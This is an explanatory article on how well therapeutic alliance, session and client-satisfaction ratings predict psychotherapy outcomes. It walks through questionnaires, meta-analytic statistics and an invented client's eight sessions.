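# Client satisfaction and therapeutic alliance ratings as predictors of psychotherapy outcomes

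## What clients rate, and what counts as a good outcome

Psychotherapy is treatment for mental distress that works mainly through conversation between a client and a trained therapist. For more than forty years, researchers and clinics have asked clients to rate, during treatment, how well they work with the therapist, how that day's session went and how satisfied they are with the service. Hundreds of studies have compared those ratings with changes in the clients' symptoms. Because a rating takes two minutes to collect and an outcome takes months, people who run clinics, train therapists or build software for supportive conversations would like to use the rating in place of the outcome. Whether they can depends a good deal on details such as which question the client answered and on which day.

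### The alliance

The alliance, also called the working alliance or therapeutic alliance, is the collaborative relationship between client and therapist. *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) took the idea from psychoanalysis and argued that it applied to every kind of therapy. Most researchers start from Bordin's definition, in which client and therapist agree on goals (what the treatment is for) and tasks (what each of them will do to get there), and form a bond of trust and attachment.

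The goals and tasks depend on the therapy. In psychoanalysis the goal is to examine lasting ways of thinking and feeling, and the client's task is to report whatever comes to mind. A behaviour therapist may aim to change one narrow habit and send the client home with a form for tallying each time they stand up for themselves. Bordin thought that the bonds also differ in kind, since handing in a tally sheet takes a different sort of trust from listening to a therapist disclose their own feelings. He expected the strength of the alliance to matter more for change than its kind, and he admitted that the idea was too new to have much direct evidence.

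Bordin wrote in a footnote that prison staff and inmates typically form an alliance too, and that its purpose is to get through their relationship with as little upset as possible. Two people can therefore cooperate smoothly toward a goal other than change.

The usual instrument is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), a questionnaire with one subscale for each of Bordin's parts. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled results from 295 separate samples, and 73 of the 105 articles new to its collection used some form of the WAI. The original has 36 items. The revised short form, the WAI-SR, has 12, and the client answers each on a five-step scale from "Seldom" to "Always". WorldVistA's *WAI-SR (53) MH TEST/SURVEY SPEC (601.712)*, a specification of the form for health-record software, includes a goal item, "My therapist and I collaborate on setting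 goals for my therapy", a bond item, "I believe my therapist likes me", and a task item, "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct".

On another task item, clients judge whether the sessions have made it clearer to them how they might change. This is close to judging their progress, so an alliance score overlaps slightly with the outcome it is supposed to predict.

Therapists can fill in a matching version. For example, clients rate "I feel that my therapist appreciates me", and therapists rate "I appreciate ___ as a person" in NIDDK's *IBSOS Working.Alliance.Inventory.Therapist WAI.T Form*, a version for therapists of people with irritable bowel syndrome. Observers can complete another version from recordings. Researchers typically collect the client's rating once, around the third or fourth session, on the theory that a relationship takes time to form. Clinics that use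 the inventory for routine feedback collect ratings more often. CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory*, a guide for member counselling centres of the Center for Collegiate Mental Health, describes a six-item version that clients complete before or after sessions. This version has no universal cutoff scores, and CCMH forbids its members to use it to evaluate staff.

Two studies of "the alliance" may have less in common than the shared term suggests. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 different measures in the studies they pooled, and they cite earlier work in which even the best-established questionnaires shared less than half of their variance (the spread in scores between people). Researchers also know little about what clients are thinking when they fill in these questionnaires. In *Clients' Perspectives of the Working Alliance Inventory*, Watson-Gaze interviewed clients who had just completed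 one.

### Satisfaction and session ratings

Satisfaction is the client's evaluation of the service received. It overlaps with the alliance, which concerns the client's working relationship with the therapist. A client may be pleased with the short waiting list and the kind receptionist but share no goals with the therapist.

Services mostly measure client satisfaction with the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, usually in its eight-item form, the CSQ-8. Clients answer each item from 1 to 4, for a total between 8 and 32. Seven items cover the quality of the service, the amount of help, whether it was the kind of service they wanted, whether it met their needs, whether they would recommend it to a friend, whether they would come back, and how satisfied they are overall. The eighth asks whether the service helped them deal better with their problems, so the total score partly reflects perceived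 outcome.

*A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* (Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues, 2022) reports CSQ-8 ratings from 338 outpatients in Trondheim, collected immediately after treatment ended. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variance in the answers, so the eight questions measure almost the same thing. Total scores bunch towards the top of the scale, and a low total doesn't show what went wrong. The researchers had added two free-text questions, and a third of the patients wrote something in them.

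Session ratings are narrower because they cover a single session, and the client makes them right after it. The Session Evaluation Questionnaire has 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "shallow" and "deep", each rated on a seven-point scale. Its depth score measures how powerful and valuable the session felt, and its smoothness score measures how comfortable it was. A third score, positivity, measures the client's mood afterwards.

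Clients' ratings of the same sessions can differ from one measure to another. *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wyler, Liebrenz and colleagues, 2021) compared telephone or video sessions with in-person sessions in which the therapist wore a face mask. Patients rated the remote sessions as less deep. The study found no significant difference in smoothness, positivity, satisfaction or alliance, although with 60 patients it could easily have missed a small one. The researchers had also changed the instructions of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ) so that patients rated that day's session. Readers of a study that uses the CSQ therefore need to check what clients thought they were rating.

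Routine care needs even shorter questionnaires. The Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale have four items each, and on paper each item is a ten-centimetre line that the client marks. At the start of a session, clients use the Outcome Rating Scale to rate how they have been doing over the past week personally, in close relationships, in work and social life, and overall. At the end, they use the Session Rating Scale to rate whether they felt heard, whether the session dealt with what they wanted to work on, whether the therapist's approach suited them, and how the session was overall. The first three items on the Session Rating Scale correspond to Bordin's bond, goals and tasks. Both totals run from 0 to 40, and therapists commonly treat a Session Rating Scale total below 36 as a cue to ask what was missing.

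### What researchers count as outcome

From here on, "outcome" means the client's state at or after the end of treatment. Researchers use the word more loosely. Pedersen and colleagues describe satisfaction itself as an essential outcome measure. In the studies that Flückiger and colleagues collected, "outcome" includes depression scores, abstinence from drugs, readmission to hospital and, in a programme for people with diabetes, a blood test. One study of ten clients included satisfaction in its outcome score, which makes any correlation between that score and the alliance hard to interpret.

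Most often, though, outcome is a score on a symptom questionnaire that the client fills in. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI) has 21 items on depressive symptoms. *A culturally adapted manual-assisted problem-solving intervention (CMAP) for adults* (Husain, Kiran and colleagues, 2023) reports a large trial in Pakistan that used a version in which scores up to 10 count as normal ups and downs, 11 to 16 as mild mood disturbance, 17 to 20 as borderline depression and 21 to 30 as moderate depression, with severe and extreme bands above that. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) comes in several lengths. The nine-item PHQ-9 covers depression over the past two weeks and runs from 0 to 27. Pedersen and colleagues used the PHQ-4, which has two questions on depression and two on anxiety. The Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45) is broader, with 45 items on distress, relationships, and functioning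 at work or in other roles, and a total from 0 to 180. Higher scores are worse on all of these but better on the Outcome Rating Scale.

Dropout, when a client leaves before the planned end of therapy, is another kind of outcome. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, since some people leave because the therapy is useless to them and others because they feel fine. Dropout also distorts the other measures. Pedersen and colleagues could analyse only patients who had completed the symptom questionnaire at the start and end of therapy and the CSQ-8 at the end. Patients who stop coming and don't reply when texted supply neither a final symptom score nor a satisfaction score, and they seem unlikely to be as satisfied as the rest.

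### One client, eight sessions

Marta is an invented client who has depression and sees a therapist once a week for eight weeks. The table includes these forms together to show where each one falls in her treatment, though hardly any clinic would give her all of them.

| Session | PHQ-9, before | Outcome Rating Scale, before | Session Rating Scale, after | Other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
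| 1 | 19 | 14 | 33 | BDI, days before: 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 35 | |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 37 | WAI-SR, after: 4.1 out of 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21 | 36 | |
| 5 | 15 | 19 | 29 | Session Evaluation Questionnaire, after: depth 6.2, smoothness 2.6, positivity 3.2 (each out of 7) |
| 6 | 12 | 22 | 35 | |
| 7 | 10 | 25 | 38 | |
| 8 | 9 | 27 | 39 | BDI, after treatment: 16; CSQ-8: 29 out of 32 |

In session 5, Marta talked about a death she had avoided mentioning. She found the session deep and rough, and her Session Rating Scale total dropped by seven points. Her PHQ-9 score was lower a week later, but we can't conclude anything from that, because one client's symptoms go up and down for many reasons.

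The third row matters more because Marta's PHQ-9 had already fallen from 19 to 14 by the time she first rated the alliance. This drop, which researchers call early gain, was half of her total improvement in treatment. If she rated the alliance highly because she was feeling better, her rating will still "predict" a good result.

The simplest measure of how much she improved is raw change, the final score minus the starting score. On the BDI that is 16 − 30 = −14. The minus sign causes confusion in this literature because, when researchers calculate change this way, as Pedersen and colleagues do, a negative correlation between satisfaction and change means that more satisfied patients improved more.

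Raw change depends partly on clients' starting scores. Those who start with very high scores tend to drop further than those who start lower, partly because they have more room to fall and partly because many of them came in during an unusually bad week. Residual gain adjusts for this by measuring how far each client's final score is from the final score typical for their starting score, which the researcher estimates from the whole sample. Suppose the typical final BDI in Marta's clinic is 4 + 0.6 × the starting score. Marta started at 30, so her expected final score was 22. She ended at 16, which is 6 points better. Another client who went from 20 to 10 also did 6 points better than expected (4 + 0.6 × 20 = 16). Their residual gains are equal, although Marta's raw change was 14 points and the other client's was 10. Many studies make the same adjustment by including the starting score in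 their statistical model alongside the rating.

Reliable improvement means a drop in score too big to put down to measurement error alone. The usual threshold is 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability). SD is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a client's score from the average. Reliability is the share of the variance that is not error, and the √2 is there because both the first and the last score contain error. With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, the threshold is about 8.8 points, and Marta's score fell by more than that. She has not necessarily recovered, because a BDI of 16 is still in the band for mild mood disturbance, and the calculation doesn't show whether the therapy caused the change.

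### From one client to many: r, r squared and d

The correlation coefficient, r, is the standard measure of whether ratings go with outcomes across many clients like Marta. To calculate it, researchers express each client's rating and outcome as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that measure. They then multiply the two numbers for each client and average the products over all clients. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line.

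Flückiger and colleagues, for example, report a correlation of r = .278 between alliance and outcome. A client whose alliance rating is one standard deviation above average can therefore expect an outcome a little over a quarter of a standard deviation better than average. Squaring r gives the proportion of variance explained, here .077, or about 8%, though "explained" in this statistical sense doesn't imply causation. Knowing a client's rating reduces the typical error in predicting that client's outcome by only about 4%.

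The same result looks larger as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. The formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts r into d by treating the clients as if they had come in two groups of equal size. For r = .278 this gives .579, the figure in the meta-analysis. If outcomes follow the usual bell curve, the average client in the better group would do better than about 72% of the worse group. Randomised trials also report d, but they use it to compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. No one assigned these clients to strong or weak alliances, so the .579 only restates the correlation in different units.

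### Three questions that sound alike

"Alliance predicts outcome" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the next.

The claim that ratings predict outcomes can mean that clients who give high ratings tend to do well. A single correlation is enough to show this, and it hardly matters when anyone filled in the forms, so satisfaction scores from the last day of treatment are good enough.

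"Predict" can mean that a rating forecasts later improvement. To test this, a researcher needs a rating taken before that improvement and has to exclude any improvement that came earlier. Marta's CSQ-8 can't be used this way because she filled it in when treatment was over. Her WAI-SR from session 3 can, provided that the researcher compares it with what happened after session 3 and leaves out the five-point improvement on the PHQ-9 she had already made by then. Such a forecast may be useful even if the alliance itself has no effect on outcome.

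Calling a rating a predictor can also mean that raising it would improve the outcome. A clinic needs to know whether this is true before it sets its therapists a target, and showing that the rating came before the outcome isn't enough. Testing it requires changing the alliance on purpose, preferably for clients chosen at random, and then measuring their symptoms. The answer may also depend on how the rating went up. Suppose Marta dislikes the homework her therapist sets. Explaining its purpose better or quietly dropping it might raise her next Session Rating Scale total by the same three points. But if the homework was what was helping her, only the explanation would leave her better off in week eight.

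## How strongly alliance ratings predict outcome

A typical study of the alliance covers about a hundred clients, which is too few to pin down a correlation. If the true correlation were .28, chance alone would scatter the results of most such studies between about .09 and .45. Researchers therefore rely on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and usually give the larger ones more weight. These are the main ones for adult therapy:

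| Year | Studies or samples | Average r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 26 | .26 | 7% |
| 2000 | 79 | .22 | 5% |
| 2002 | 100 | .21 | 4% |
| 2011 | 190 | .275 | 8% |
| 2018 | 295 | .278 | 8% |

Horvath and Symonds carried out the first meta-analysis. Their average is close to the latest one, from 2018, by Flückiger and colleagues, who take the small changes in between as a sign that the estimate is stable. But some of that stability comes from reusing data. The 2018 average draws on 306 studies, and Horvath, Del Re and colleagues had already used 201 of them in their 2011 meta-analysis, *Alliance in Individual Psychotherapy*. They had taken most of their older studies from earlier meta-analyses.

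The newer studies alone are a better test. The 105 that Flückiger and colleagues added have an average correlation of .22, compared with .26 for the older ones in the same model. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = .041), and Flückiger and colleagues suggest that shorter questionnaires or a wider mix of studies could account for it. Horvath and colleagues had already found a faint downward trend (p = .082), which they attributed to recent researchers more often adjusting for initial severity and early gain before calculating the correlation. Whatever the reason, .278 is more likely too high than too low for a study starting now.

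Later reviews, including *Psychotherapy Works*, still quote this figure, and the newer meta-analyses mostly address narrower questions such as therapy over the internet. *Psychotherapy Works* also cites comparable results for children and adolescents, couples, families and groups. In *Prediction of Treatment Outcome From Relationship Variables in Child and Adolescent Therapy*, Shirk and Karver pooled 23 studies and found a modest association in children, similar to the one in adults. This similarity was not obvious in advance, because children rarely choose to come to therapy and often disagree with their parents about what it is for.

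### How the 2018 analysis pooled its studies

Flückiger and colleagues included a study if its authors called their measure a measure of alliance, it followed more than five adult clients in real treatment, and it reported an outcome from the end of treatment. They screened 5,770 articles from 2011 to 2017 and found 105 new studies that qualified. Together with the older studies, these provided 1,465 correlations.

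Each sample contributed about five correlations, often because a research team had used several outcome questionnaires. Correlations from the same clients are not independent evidence, so Flückiger and colleagues used a three-level model, in which correlations are grouped by outcome and outcomes are grouped by study. The model accounts for similarity among results from the same study, so results from six questionnaires in one study don't count as six independent findings.

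The researchers converted each correlation, r, into Fisher's z, which is ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The chance error in z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of clients, and unlike the error in r, it hardly depends on the size of the true correlation. With 100 clients, it is about 0.10. The researchers then averaged the z values and converted the result back into r.

The model is also a random-effects model, which allows each study to have its own true correlation and estimates both the average of these correlations and how widely they vary. The estimated average is .278, and the 95% interval of .256 to .299 shows how precisely we know that average. The correlation in any particular clinic could easily lie outside the interval.

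I² measures how much of the variation between studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. If every study were estimating the same correlation, the weighted squared distances of the results from their average would add up to about 294, one less than the number of samples. They actually add up to about 1,018. The excess over 294 is about 71% of that total, close to the published I² of 70.8%.

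Two trials in the collection found very different correlations between the alliance and outcome. Among 212 people in Dutch community mental health care, therapists' ratings of the alliance had a correlation of .02 with recorded readmissions to hospital. Among 241 clients in an American trial, the correlation between the alliance and whether the problem had been solved was .52. Clients and therapists rated both, using a single item for the outcome. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide in samples of this size, but the trials differed in who rated the alliance and in how they measured outcome.

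Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which would inflate the average. Flückiger and colleagues found no sign of this when they plotted the size of each correlation against its precision, and they calculated that more than 1,000 unpublished studies would be needed to bring the average down to zero. The second check is weak because hardly anyone thinks the true average is zero, and far fewer missing studies could lower it from .28 to .24. A 2011 comparison is more reassuring, since unpublished theses averaged .28 and journal articles .29. However, Horvath and colleagues found that larger samples tended to give smaller correlations (r = −.25 between sample size and result). They called the pattern puzzling because the lowest results came from studies with 100 to 200 clients, not from the largest studies.

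### Early ratings and late ratings

Flückiger and colleagues then looked for moderators, which are study features associated with a higher or lower correlation. The most important one for prediction is when in treatment someone rates the alliance.

| Time of the rating | r in 2018 | Number of samples | r in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (sessions 1 to 5) | .22 | 182 | .25 |
| Middle of treatment | .21 | 51 | .25 |
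| Late (last few sessions) | .30 | 41 | .39 |
| Average of several ratings | .29 | 73 | .31 |

The differences between these rows are statistically significant (p < .001 in both analyses). Ratings from the middle of treatment predict outcome no better than early ones, even though they are made closer to it. The correlation rises only near the end of treatment, when clients complete the alliance form and the final symptom questionnaire at almost the same time.

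The four rows in the 2018 column average about .24, weighted by the number of samples. This is lower than .278 because the moderator model adjusts more strictly for correlations that come from the same sample. The drop from .278 to .22 is therefore due partly to timing and partly to statistical method.

The fair figure for forecasting outcomes is still .22, because little is left to forecast by the time clients give a late rating. Marta's PHQ-9 score, for example, had already fallen from 19 to 10 by session 7, and it ended at 9. An average of several ratings has the same problem, because it usually includes some from late in treatment.

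A correlation of .22 accounts for about 5% of the variance in outcome (.22² = .048). Suppose that final BDI scores in a clinic have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predicting the clinic's average for every client will typically be off by 10 points, and using the early rating reduces the typical error to about 9.8.

Even the correlation for early ratings may overstate how well the alliance predicts outcome, because a rating from session 4 can reflect how ill the client was at intake and any improvement in the first three sessions. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) examined this question with 60 samples. Measurement error in a single rating has the opposite effect, making the correlation look weaker than it is.

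Five per cent is small, but it compares well with other predictors. Referring to the overall figure of .275, Horvath and colleagues rank the alliance, along with differences between therapists, among the strongest and most robust documented predictors of success in therapy. That ranking reflects how hard outcomes are to predict as much as it reflects the alliance's predictive strength.

### Raters, treatments and diagnoses

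Alliance ratings predict outcome about equally well whoever makes them. In the 2018 analysis, the correlation was .25 for clients' ratings, .22 for therapists', .22 for observers' and .25 for those of other people, such as partners. Observers' ratings were the least predictive in 1991 but the most predictive in 2011, at .29 against .28 for clients and .20 for therapists. This change in rank is probably noise, whereas clients' ratings have been the most predictive or close to it each time. Clients' ratings are also the cheapest for clinics to collect.

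A related worry is that the same person often rates both the alliance and the outcome. Horvath and colleagues found an average correlation of .29 when the same person rated both and .25 when different people did. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .078), but it had come closer to significance with each successive meta-analysis.

The type of therapy doesn't seem to matter much either. The 2018 averages run from .20 for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which uses structured exercises to change thoughts and habits, to .28 for interpersonal therapy, which focuses on current relationships. Counselling is at .23, psychodynamic therapy at .24 and humanistic therapy at .26. Chance alone would usually produce larger differences. In 2011, CBT was at .35, above psychodynamic therapy, so its lower rank in 2018 is weak evidence that the alliance matters less in CBT. The results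 fit Bordin's view that the alliance is part of every kind of therapy, although the interpersonal average is based on only nine samples and the humanistic average on eleven.

Diagnosis matters more:

| Clients' diagnosis | r in 2018 | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use disorder | .14 | 29 |
| Eating disorder | .15 | 11 |
| Anxiety disorder | .24 | 23 |
| Depression | .26 | 54 |
| Schizophrenia | .30 | 12 |
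| Post-traumatic stress disorder | .31 | 7 |
| Borderline personality disorder | .32 | 9 |

The low figure for substance use has several possible causes, and the data can't separate them. Substance use researchers often count dropout as the outcome, and dropout correlates less strongly with the alliance than symptoms do. Their samples also include more clients from ethnic minorities than the other samples do. Many of these clients have several serious problems at once, any of which can end a treatment that was going well. The .32 for borderline personality disorder is no more reliable, because the values from its nine samples range from .00 to .78.

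Narrower categories of studies do not necessarily have more uniform results. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* pools six studies of one treatment for one diagnosis and reports a correlation of about −.16, with an interval from about −.25 to −.06. The sign is negative only because higher scores mean worse symptoms. In the 2018 collection, one study of 23 clients with the same disorder reported a correlation of .69.

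The correlation between alliance and outcome also varies with the outcome measure. It averages .28 for the Beck Depression Inventory, .24 for the Outcome Questionnaire-45 and .30 for global judgements of how the client is doing, but only .18 for dropout and .17 for risk behaviour. It is slightly lower for measures specific to the client's disorder than for other measures (.23 against .26). Randomised trials and other designs give nearly the same average (.24 and .25).

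None of these moderators accounts for most of the variation in results. Horvath and colleagues noted that results varied about as much within each category as across the whole collection, which also makes real differences between categories hard to detect. Almost all the samples come from North America, Europe and other English-speaking countries. Results may differ even among these places. Seven samples from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg averaged .11 lower than the American ones, although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

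### Therapy by website, video and telephone

In most internet-based treatments, clients work through exercises online while a therapist guides them, often in writing. Flückiger and colleagues analysed remote treatments separately and found no drop in the average, which was .275 in 23 samples, although several researchers had expected the alliance to matter less when client and therapist hardly meet. *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders* (Probst, Berger and Flückiger, 2019) also pooled 18 studies with 23 samples and almost the same number of participants, and reported .252. The two analyses probably used most or all of the same data, so the gap gives some idea of how much the method of calculation can shift the result.

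The figure fell as more studies came in. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (April 2026) puts it at .21, based on 82 correlations from 40 samples with 2,864 participants. This is lower than the well-known .278, but the difference may reflect when participants rated the alliance. In 14 of the 18 articles on remote treatment that Flückiger and colleagues had used, they rated it between the second and fourth week. If the newer studies did the same, their result should be compared with the figure for early ratings in face-to-face therapy, which is .22. Neither the diagnosis nor the amount of face-to-face contact systematically changed the result.

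In the same meta-analysis, the task subscale of the Working Alliance Inventory had a correlation of .25 with outcome, the goal subscale .19 and the bond subscale .12. The task subscale therefore explained about 6% of the variance in outcome, more than four times the 1.4% explained by the bond subscale. Probst and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier, with correlations of .28 for task and .16 for bond.

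*Alliance in internet-based interventions* interprets the bond's weaker link with outcome as a shift towards the cognitive and collaborative side of the alliance when treatment moves online. This is plausible, since a client who only exchanges messages with a therapist has less to base a bond on. Task ratings may also predict outcome better because one task item comes close to measuring progress, while the bond items don't. The 2018 analysis didn't pool the subscales separately, so it doesn't show whether the bond is also the weakest predictor in person. Still, for forecasting the results of an online treatment from one question, it is better to ask whether the work makes sense to the client than whether the client feels liked.

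The correlation is lower for therapy by video or telephone than for internet-based programmes, even though video and telephone sessions are more like ordinary ones. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) gives an average of .15 across 34 samples with 4,862 participants, or about 2% of the variance. One explanation in the paper is that the therapist has less influence on the outcome at a distance. This is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for internet-based programmes, where the therapist is usually less involved. The 95% interval is .07 to .24, which includes the .22 for early ratings in face-to-face therapy. As in ordinary therapy, the correlation was higher for late ratings. It was also higher when patients judged the outcome themselves.

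There is less evidence on therapy conducted entirely in writing. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based treatment, found significant correlations between alliance and improvement for 8 of 13 interventions. The alliance predicted later outcomes for 6 of the 7 interventions where this was tested. These counts are much less informative than an average correlation, because a small study can miss a true correlation of .2.

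### The alliance and dropout

Clients with weaker alliances are more likely to leave therapy early, but the results of two meta-analyses seem to differ on how much more likely. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) covers 11 studies of individual therapy with 1,301 adults and reports d = .55, which it describes as moderately strong. Flückiger and colleagues found r = .18 across 27 samples, one of the weakest results in their analysis. Horvath and colleagues had also found r = .18, across 19 samples, within months of the 2010 study.

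Much of the disagreement disappears once both results are in the same units. A d of .55 means that the clients who stayed had alliance ratings about half a standard deviation higher than those who left. If the two groups were the same size, this would equal r = .27. Usually fewer people leave than stay, and the same d then gives a smaller r because an uneven split leaves less variance to explain. If one client in four drops out, a d of .55 corresponds to r = .23, which leaves the gap between .23 and .18 still to be explained.

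Differences in which studies were included could easily produce a gap of that size. In the 2018 collection, the dropout data came largely from substance use programmes, where people leave for many reasons unrelated to the therapist. In the 2010 analysis, the association was stronger in longer treatments and inpatient settings, and weaker in samples where more clients had finished high school, so a different mix of clinics would have changed the average. That average was also not very precise, because it came from only 11 studies.

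For a clinic that wants early warning of dropout, comparing a client who will leave early with one who will stay may be more useful than either coefficient. If ratings in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, a d of .55 means that the client who stays has the higher alliance rating in about 65% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An r of .18, converted as if the groups were equal in size, gives about 60%.

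### Two clients drawn at random

The same kind of comparison works for symptoms. Suppose Marta's clinic picks two clients at random, Marta and Jonas, and looks only at their alliance ratings, which are 4.1 for Marta and 3.6 for Jonas. How often will the client with the higher rating have the better outcome?

If ratings and outcomes are both normally distributed (strictly, if they are jointly normal), the probability is

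½ + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin gives an angle in radians. To see where this comes from, take the difference between the two clients' ratings and the difference between their outcomes. Across all possible pairs, the two differences have the same correlation r as the original scores, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The higher rating picks the better outcome whenever both differences have the same sign. Now rescale the differences so that the cloud of pairs is perfectly round. The boundary where the ratings are equal and the boundary where the outcomes are equal become two straight lines through its centre. With no correlation they cross at right angles, and the signs agree in exactly half of the circle. A positive correlation tilts one line towards the other, which widens the two sectors where the signs agree. The angle of the tilt is arcsin(r).

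| Correlation | r | Higher rating goes with better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average, 2018 | .278 | 59% |
| Task subscale, internet-based | .25 | 58% |
| Early ratings, face to face | .22 | 57% |
| Internet-based, whole scale | .21 | 57% |
| Teletherapy | .15 | 55% |
| Bond subscale, internet-based | .12 | 54% |

The formula also gives the chance that a client with an above-average rating will have an above-average outcome. *How important is the therapeutic relationship?*, an online essay about the 2018 analysis, puts that chance at 59%.

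If a clinic compared two clients' early alliance ratings and predicted a better outcome for the client with the higher one, it would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions are more accurate when the two ratings are far apart. When one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, accuracy rises to about 63%. These percentages are approximate because real ratings bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. Marta's and Jonas's ratings differ by half a point on a five-point scale, which gives the clinic very little reason to expect that she will end up better off than he will.

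## How satisfaction ratings relate to symptom change

Early alliance ratings account for about 5% of the variance in outcome, while in two groups of Norwegian outpatients, satisfaction accounted for 13% and 21% of the variance in improvement. This comparison is biased toward satisfaction because the outpatients rated it after their treatment had ended, at the same time as their final symptoms.

### The size of the correlations

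Among 323 outpatients in Trondheim, Pedersen and colleagues found a correlation of .36 between the CSQ-8 total and improvement on the PHQ-4, a four-question measure of depression and anxiety. They used a rank correlation, which compares how patients rank on satisfaction with how they rank on improvement. This method suits satisfaction scores because they cluster near the maximum.

The same clinic later switched to a shorter form, the CSQ-4, and the correlation was higher. In *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items*, Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues (2023) report that satisfaction correlated at .46 with improvement on the PHQ-4 in 433 patients, and at .53 with functioning at the end of treatment in 444 patients. To measure functioning, patients rated from 0 to 8 how much their problem interfered with work, running a home, close relationships and two kinds of leisure.

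The CSQ-4 agrees with outcome better than the CSQ-8 does (.46 versus .36), possibly because of which four questions it keeps. One of them, whether the service helped patients deal better with their problems, is close to a question about outcome, and it makes up a quarter of the CSQ-4 but only an eighth of the CSQ-8. The difference could also be due to chance (p is about .10).

The correlations are much lower in children's therapy. *Parent- and therapist-rated treatment satisfaction following routine child cognitive-behavioral therapy* (Viefhaus, Döpfner and colleagues, 2020) studied 795 children aged 6 to 10 at a university clinic in Germany. Most had attention, conduct or anxiety problems, and they attended 43 sessions on average. At the end of treatment, a parent (usually the mother) and the therapist each completed a satisfaction questionnaire. Parents also filled in a 113-item checklist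 of the child's problems near the start and at the end, and therapists rated the child's overall impairment. In the table, a positive correlation always means that more satisfied people reported better results.

| Who rated satisfaction | Measure of the client's state | r with improvement | r with a better state at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian outpatients, CSQ-8 | Own symptoms (PHQ-4) | .36 | not reported |
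| Norwegian outpatients, CSQ-4 | Own symptoms (PHQ-4) for improvement, own functioning for final state | .46 | .53 |
| Parents of German children | Parent's problem checklist | .12 | .26 |
| Parents of German children | Therapist's impairment rating | .25 | .32 |
| Therapists of German children | Parent's problem checklist | .14 | .27 |
| Therapists of German children | Therapist's impairment rating | .40 | .51 |

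A parent's satisfaction explained only about 1.4% of the variance in how much the child's problems had lessened on the checklist. Parents whose children improved most were hardly more satisfied than the rest. On average, the children improved by 0.62 standard deviations, and 94% of parents were predominantly or completely satisfied, compared with 70% of therapists.

Other studies of children's services also found weak relations or none. *Clinical Outcome, Consumer Satisfaction, and Ad Hoc Ratings of Improvement* (Lambert, Salzer and Bickman, 1998) examined the practice among clinics and managed care organisations of judging effectiveness by satisfaction or by asking clients whether they had improved. It found almost no relation between satisfaction and change on standard symptom measures. Viefhaus and colleagues cite two more studies that found no correlation, and a third, of 3,860 adolescents,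 in which changes in problems and functioning explained 3% of the variance in parents' satisfaction. Several other studies found a positive relation, though many were small, with 41 to 180 participants.

The gap between the adult and child results has no settled explanation. The Norwegian patients rated both their treatment and their own symptoms, and a person's general mood can affect both ratings (shared-rater bias, which the next section examines). Parents were rating a service delivered mostly to their children. They may also have been thinking more about the therapist than the result. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the relationship with the therapist 3.70 and the success of the treatment 2.96.

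The true correlation across the whole clinic may be somewhat stronger than .12, because Viefhaus and colleagues had to leave out 269 families with at least ten sessions but incomplete questionnaires. Therapists reported that the children in these families had improved less and that their parents had cooperated less. Excluding families who were probably both less satisfied and less helped narrows the spread of scores, which usually lowers a correlation.

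### Agreement at the end is not prediction

In both Norwegian studies and the German one, people rated their satisfaction only after treatment ended. The correlations show how closely two judgements made at about the same time agree. They can't show that satisfaction predicts improvement, because the improvement had already happened.

A clinic can't tell whether satisfying clients makes them better just from seeing that satisfied clients have improved more. The data would look the same if improvement made clients satisfied and satisfaction had no effect on improvement.

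Testing whether satisfaction predicts outcome requires ratings from early in treatment. Very few studies have them, whereas 182 samples have early alliance ratings. If satisfaction follows the same pattern as the alliance, early ratings will correlate less strongly with outcome than late ones. The difference would probably be at least as large as it is for the alliance, because some satisfaction questions are about help already received.

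Evidence on whether session ratings of depth and smoothness predict outcomes is also limited. Researchers often use these ratings to compare kinds of session, as Wyler and colleagues did with remote and in-person appointments. Before using the scores to forecast outcomes, a clinic would need to know whether deep sessions are followed by better ones. Marta, for example, rated her fifth session deep but rough. That is a good sign if depth predicts improvement but a warning if smoothness does, and her therapist can't tell which from the scores alone.

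### How far clients came and where they ended up

Satisfaction also seems to depend more on how clients are at the end of therapy than on how much they have changed. In every row of the table that has both figures, the correlation with the final state is higher.

The German checklist results show how this can happen. Parents whose satisfaction was one standard deviation above average had children who typically started treatment about 3 points below the average for problems and ended about 5 points below it. These children had therefore improved by only about 2 points more than average, on a measure where individual improvements had a standard deviation of about 18. Much of what made their final scores look good was already there at the start. Residual gain, which adjusts for the starting score, would give a correlation of around .2, between the .12 for raw improvement and the .26 for final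 state. (These figures are estimates from the averages and correlations in the paper.)

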